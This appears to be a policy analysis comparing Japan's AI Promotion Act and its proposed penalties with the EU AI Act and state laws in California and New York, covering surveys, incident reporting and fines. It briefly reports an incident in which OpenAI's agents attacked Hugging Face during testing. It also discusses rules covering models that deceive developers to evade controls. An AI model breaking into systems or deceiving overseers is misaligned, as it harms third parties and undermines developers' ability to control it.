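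Neither study was about AI that can write computer code or attack a network, and chatbots lack the friendly faces that some robots have. People can also like robots without thinking they are safe. Comparing national averages can't separate the effect of animism from other differences between Japan and America. To test that effect, researchers would have to find out whether more animist people in Japan fear AI less than less animist people there do.

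Culture may well affect how people in Japan talk about AI, and it clearly affects the images officials choose, but it is a weak explanation of the survey results. The shrinking workforce seems at least as plausible, because people have less reason to fear machines taking jobs when employers can't fill the jobs they have. That explanation has not been properly tested here either, and it would need to fit South Korea, India and Nigeria as well.

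### Has public opinion moved policy?

Officials have cited public anxiety in government papers since they began work on the AI Promotion Act. In its summary of the panel's interim report, the government wrote that many people were uneasy about AI and that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using it. The government therefore had to ensure that AI was trustworthy, for instance through transparency, to advance its development and use. The first AI Basic Plan made the same connection when it promised to "dispel public anxiety".

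The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, made the same argument in its January 2025 comments on the panel's draft. It agreed that many companies felt uneasy about using AI because of problems such as unreliable quality, and said this unease urgently needed to be removed so that AI could spread through society and Japan could compete. Better testing could reasonably address this concern about faulty products, but it would do little to reassure someone who feared an AI system that worked very well and could not be stopped.

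The reasoning assumes that anxiety is an important cause of low use. There is some support for this, as KPMG found that people who thought regulation was adequate were also more likely to use AI (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match). But cause and effect could run the other way, since people who use AI every day without trouble may conclude that the rules are working.

Comparison with the United States casts doubt on the idea that fear keeps people in Japan from using AI. According to the Cabinet Office's figures, people in the United States were more than twice as likely as people in Japan to have used generative AI, yet they were also much more likely to be mainly concerned about it. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but worry has plainly not stopped Americans from using AI. In Japan, language, habit and a lack of obvious uses may be bigger obstacles than fear.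 If so, reassuring people would not raise use by much, and the government would have less reason to treat safety mainly as a way of promoting AI.

Public opinion has had less visible effect on how strict the rules are. The panel knew that 77 per cent of people wanted regulation and still recommended a law without penalties. Public attitudes were already clear before the government changed its mind in 2026, so they can't explain the change. Claude Mythos, the attacks by AI agents and some companies' refusal to answer officials are much better explanations, because all of them were new.

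In November 2026, the review working group cited growing worry about cyberattacks, CBRNE threats and AI that behaves unexpectedly. This was an important change, because officials were now citing worry as a reason to put duties on powerful AI services as well as to reassure people about AI in general. But none of the three surveys can confirm that this worry had grown. KPMG asked about cybersecurity, but its fieldwork ended about a year before the period the group described, and Ipsos's figure for nervousness is not about any particular danger. It is hard to tell whether the group was describing the public or the people its members talked to.

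The surveys suggest that the government could pass penalties without much public resistance. Across the advanced economies, only one person in five told KPMG that there was already too much regulation of AI. But there is also little sign of strong public pressure to pass them. Most people have mixed feelings and few can name a single AI rule, so a minister who delays the bill is unlikely to lose many votes.

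## How do Japan's rules differ from those of the United States and the European Union?

The European Union has the strictest rules for frontier AI. Its AI Act makes developers assess and reduce the largest risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The United States has no general federal AI statute, but California already regulates frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. Japan's current law gives officials less power over developers than any of these laws. The revision outlined in November would set fines close to California's. It would also let officials order a company to correct its safeguards, which California's law does not.

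### The European Union

Most of the EU AI Act is about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that carry "systemic risk". A speaker at an event reported by the University of Tokyo (2025) said systemic risk includes AI that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, AI that humans cannot control, and harmful discrimination and disinformation. The EU had therefore covered both misuse and loss of control more than two years before Japan's review working group proposed rules on "unexpected behaviour".

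The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. This provision is a good answer to an objection from a member of Japan's working group, who said that developers will need less and less computing power for the same abilities.

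The EU also considers the number of users, presuming that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But this is only one of several grounds for designating a model, whereas Japan's new duties would not apply to a service with too few users, however capable it was.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must:

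1. test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
4. protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains the duties in more detail. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties.

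The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company for refusing to comply with these demands or for breaching the original duties. Japan's indirect penalty would not apply to breaches of the original duties.

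The EU does not approve models before release, and neither do the American states. Japan's decision against such a system is therefore quite ordinary.

Japan's working group worried about how to enforce a law against a company with no office in the country, a problem the EU has partly solved. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model, though some open-source models that carry no systemic risk are exempt. Japan already requires foreign telecommunications companies to name a representative in the country, so it could easily ask the same of AI providers. Officials would then know where to send an order, although the representative couldn't hand over model weights stored in California.

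### The United States

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. No court can enforce the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

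The US federal government still has power over developers, and in June it made Anthropic close access to two models. A developer may well take an informal request from the US government more seriously than a formal one from the Japanese government.

In the United States, binding rules written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a university or a small start-up would not face most of them.

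The state defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

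Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company can comply by following a weak plan. But the plan is public, so competitors, journalists and customers can criticise it.

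New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in early 2026, it closely resembles California's law, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers. From 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, according to Infobae.

### The rules compared

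The Japanese proposal in this table is still only an outline. "FLOP" stands for the calculations used in training.

| | Japan, in force | Japan, proposed | European Union | American states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of highly capable AI services with enough users in Japan; no figures yet | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | California and New York: developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
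| Duties before release | No specific ones | Safety measures, with details in guidelines | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from attack | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | No duty | Serious harm or a concrete risk of it; deadline undecided | Serious incidents, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
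| Investigation powers | Officials can ask for information | Demand reports, recommend and order corrections; inspections undecided | Demand documents, evaluate models, require restriction or withdrawal | California relies on published documents, company reports and lawsuits; New York adds a supervising office |
| Penalties | None | For ignoring a request or an order; 100 million yen according to Nikkei | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
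| Testing body | Japan AISI, with the developer's consent | Japan AISI, possibly with a role in investigations | The AI Office or experts it appoints | No state body; a federal centre tests by agreement |

The EU's advantage in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the power to test a model is only as useful as the people who do the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has less legal power than the EU's AI Office, but it has tested unreleased models from the leading American developers. Japan is trying to get closer to that kind of access through cooperation.

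### A hospital attack under each law

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that in 2027 criminals use a popular American model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals use, and to write code that exploits it. Over one weekend they shut down 30 hospitals in Osaka, Lyon, Los Angeles and New York. Four patients die because ambulances have to take them to hospitals further away, and the damage is $400 million. On Monday the developer finds the attackers' conversations in its records. The model exceeds every compute threshold, and the developer's annual turnover is $50 billion.

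Under current Japanese law, the developer does not have to tell the government anything. If officials learn of the model's role from the police or the press, they can ask for the records under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, because people's rights have plainly been infringed. The developer ought to cooperate but faces no penalty for staying silent.

If Japan's Diet passed the proposed outline as it stands, the developer would have to report the attack. The deadline could be Thursday if Japan chose a 72-hour limit, or Tuesday two weeks later if it chose 15 days. A developer that stayed silent might not be fined until officials had discovered the model's role themselves, asked about it and been refused.

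That would fall short of state minister Akihisa Shiozaki's stated aim. According to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, he said the rules were meant to ensure authorities could get full information when necessary or in an emergency.

In the European Union, the developer must report the incident to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the code of practice it has two days, until Wednesday, if the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The disruption may not count as irreversible if the hospitals can restore their records from backups, but the code also sets limits of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten days for deaths. The first report can be short, with more detail to follow. If the developer conceals the incident, the Commission can fine it for the concealment itself, demand its records and require it to restrict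 the model.

**California.** The developer probably has no duty to report the attack as a critical safety incident, because four deaths and $400 million in damage are below the state's thresholds and the criminals were directing the model throughout. If an agent had carried out the whole attack by itself and seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office. If lives were still in immediate danger, it would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer failed to report.

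New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but it applies only if the attack counts as a critical safety incident. New York largely follows California's definition of that term, so the ordinary version of the attack might not qualify there either. Illinois has the same deadline as New York, so a company that has to report in both states can prepare one report for both.

The White House accord would not add to the developer's duty to report. An outside auditor might later ask why the developer's safeguards failed, which would be useful but too late to help a hospital that weekend.

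Japan's proposal has light penalties, but it would cover this attack more clearly than California's law does. California's definitions suit a catastrophe with a large death toll or an AI that acts alone. The Japanese proposal covers cyberattacks that seriously disrupt society, as well as a concrete risk of serious harm. Google asked to limit reports to cases such as actual serious harm in Japan, which would have removed part of this advantage.

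The example also shows why Japan needs a reporting duty of its own. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign governments. The Commission might warn the Japanese government as a courtesy, but if the attackers had hit only Osaka, the Commission might never have received a report.

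### An escape during a test

Japan's proposal would leave out much of what happens in testing, including incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The EU has a similar gap, though probably a smaller one. The speaker at the University of Tokyo event said that models used for research, development and prototypes were in principle exempt. The exemption is reassuring for researchers, as the speaker suggested, but less so when a prototype can break into another company's systems. However, developers who follow the code of practice must start assessing risks before release, and a model already on the European market does not become exempt just because its developer runs a new test on it.

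California's law goes furthest, covering development and internal use as well as release. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. Whether the Hugging Face attack met this definition would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's controls, and a break-in alone might not be enough.

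Japan could borrow the idea and require a report whenever an unreleased system defeats its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt.

### The largest fines

A developer with $50 billion in turnover could face these maximum fines:

- **European Union:** $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of turnover.
- **New York:** $3 million for a repeat violation, or about half an hour of turnover.
- **California:** $1 million per violation, or about ten and a half minutes.
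- **Japan, proposed:** about $627,000 if Nikkei's figure is right, or less than seven minutes.
- **Japan, in force:** nothing.

The European maximum fine is about 2,400 times the reported Japanese one. A higher European figure, 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, also appears in Japanese discussions, including slides by the lawyers behind the 2024 draft law. That maximum applies to the Act's most serious breaches, such as using AI for a banned purpose. The limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover.

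These amounts are maximums. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate to the breach, and by early December it had had the power to impose fines for just four months. In California, a company that failed to report, misled the state and ignored its own safety plan could face a separate penalty for each violation, but a few million dollars in penalties would not change its plans.

A company may obey to protect its reputation even if the fine is small, but probably not when a truthful answer would do it serious harm. A developer that had ignored warnings about its model might rather pay $627,000 than hand over the evidence, particularly if the evidence could help victims sue.

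Japan could set a fine that is more than a token without copying the European one. Its recent law on competition in smartphone software, which applies to Apple and Google, sets a surcharge of 20 per cent of the relevant sales in Japan. If the imaginary developer earned 2 per cent of its turnover in Japan and the same rate applied to all of those sales, the charge would be $200 million. That rate is probably too high for a late report, but the law shows that Japan is willing to threaten large American technology companies with serious penalties. The working group said that the level of the AI fine should follow Japan's other digital laws, which gives the government a reason to consider a fine based on sales.

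### Is Japan a "middle way"?

Commentators often describe Japan's approach as a compromise between a strict Europe and a permissive America. Mondaq's *Overview Of Japan's AI Governance* contrasts Japan's "hybrid model" with the EU's binding rules and America's voluntary frameworks. Arisa Ema also places Japan between the two, as a mediator. The Cabinet Office was more ambitious, describing the AI Promotion Act in its November 2025 slides as a legal system that would be a model for the world.

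Faisal, by contrast, calls Japan "the most permissive major economy on AI regulation" until the proposed penalties take effect. For frontier AI under the law in force, this description is closer to the truth. On paper, the AI Promotion Act requires more of companies than US federal law does, because it instructs them to cooperate. But the leading American developers must also comply with California's law, which imposes binding duties and fines.

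Japan's "hybrid" approach is also less distinctive than it sounds. In Mondaq's account, Japan combines guidelines with existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Nearly every country does that. In May 2024, the Japanese government's AI Strategy Team wrote in its summary of AI policy that other countries were also aiming for a mixture of soft and binding law.

The description of Japan as a middle way is most accurate for the proposal's enforcement powers. Japanese officials would be able to order a developer to correct its safeguards, which goes beyond California's system of published plans and lawsuits. They would still have less power than the European Commission, which can evaluate a model itself and fine a company for the original fault. The description also fits Japan's diplomacy fairly well, since the government has spent three years promoting a code that both the United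 States and the European Union could accept.

On most other points, the proposal is closer to California's rules than to the EU's. Japan and California both target a small number of powerful systems and leave the rest of AI mainly to other laws, while the EU regulates frontier models as one part of a much larger statute that also covers schools, employers and the police. Neither Japan nor California plans fines large enough to hurt a leading developer financially.

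California, however, makes developers publish their safety plans, while the duties listed in Japan's outline involve reports to the government. Japan has good reason to want confidential reports, because they can include details that would help an attacker if published. But if officials misread or ignore a report, the public won't know. Japan can already get some of the benefit of California's approach, because its officials and journalists can read the plans published there. They could, for instance, press a developer to explain how a safeguard described in English performs in Japanese.

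### Changes in Europe and America

Describing Japan, the United States and the European Union as holding three fixed positions was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. The lawyers behind the 2024 draft law used President Biden's executive order as their American example when they compared Japan with other countries, but President Trump revoked that order less than a year later. A comparison based on it would now be wrong, and so would one that treats American rules as entirely voluntary, because states have since passed binding laws.

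The EU has partly relaxed its AI rules. Critics inside and outside the EU complained that the rules were too strict, and in November 2025 the EU began considering ways to simplify them, according to the AI Quality Management Initiative (2026), a Japanese consortium. The resulting changes took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

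This delay is decent evidence that a broad AI law is hard to carry out, which supports the working group's preference for a narrow one. Opponents of regulation in Japan could also cite it as proof that even Europe is having second thoughts, but it does little to support a case against rules for frontier developers. The EU kept those developers' duties in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them days after the delay took effect.

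The states' position could also change. The AI Quality Management Initiative noted that an American federal framework had begun to take shape in March 2026, and the Trump administration has wanted one national standard in place of differing state laws. If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws with weak rules, the Japanese proposal could end up stricter than anything in the United States, and Japan would then have to decide whether to keep its penalties when American companies complained. If Congress instead adopted strong reporting duties, Japan could accept a translation of the same report to avoid duplicate work. Either way, Japan will need its own legal right to the information, since a foreign legislature can repeal its law without Japan's agreement.
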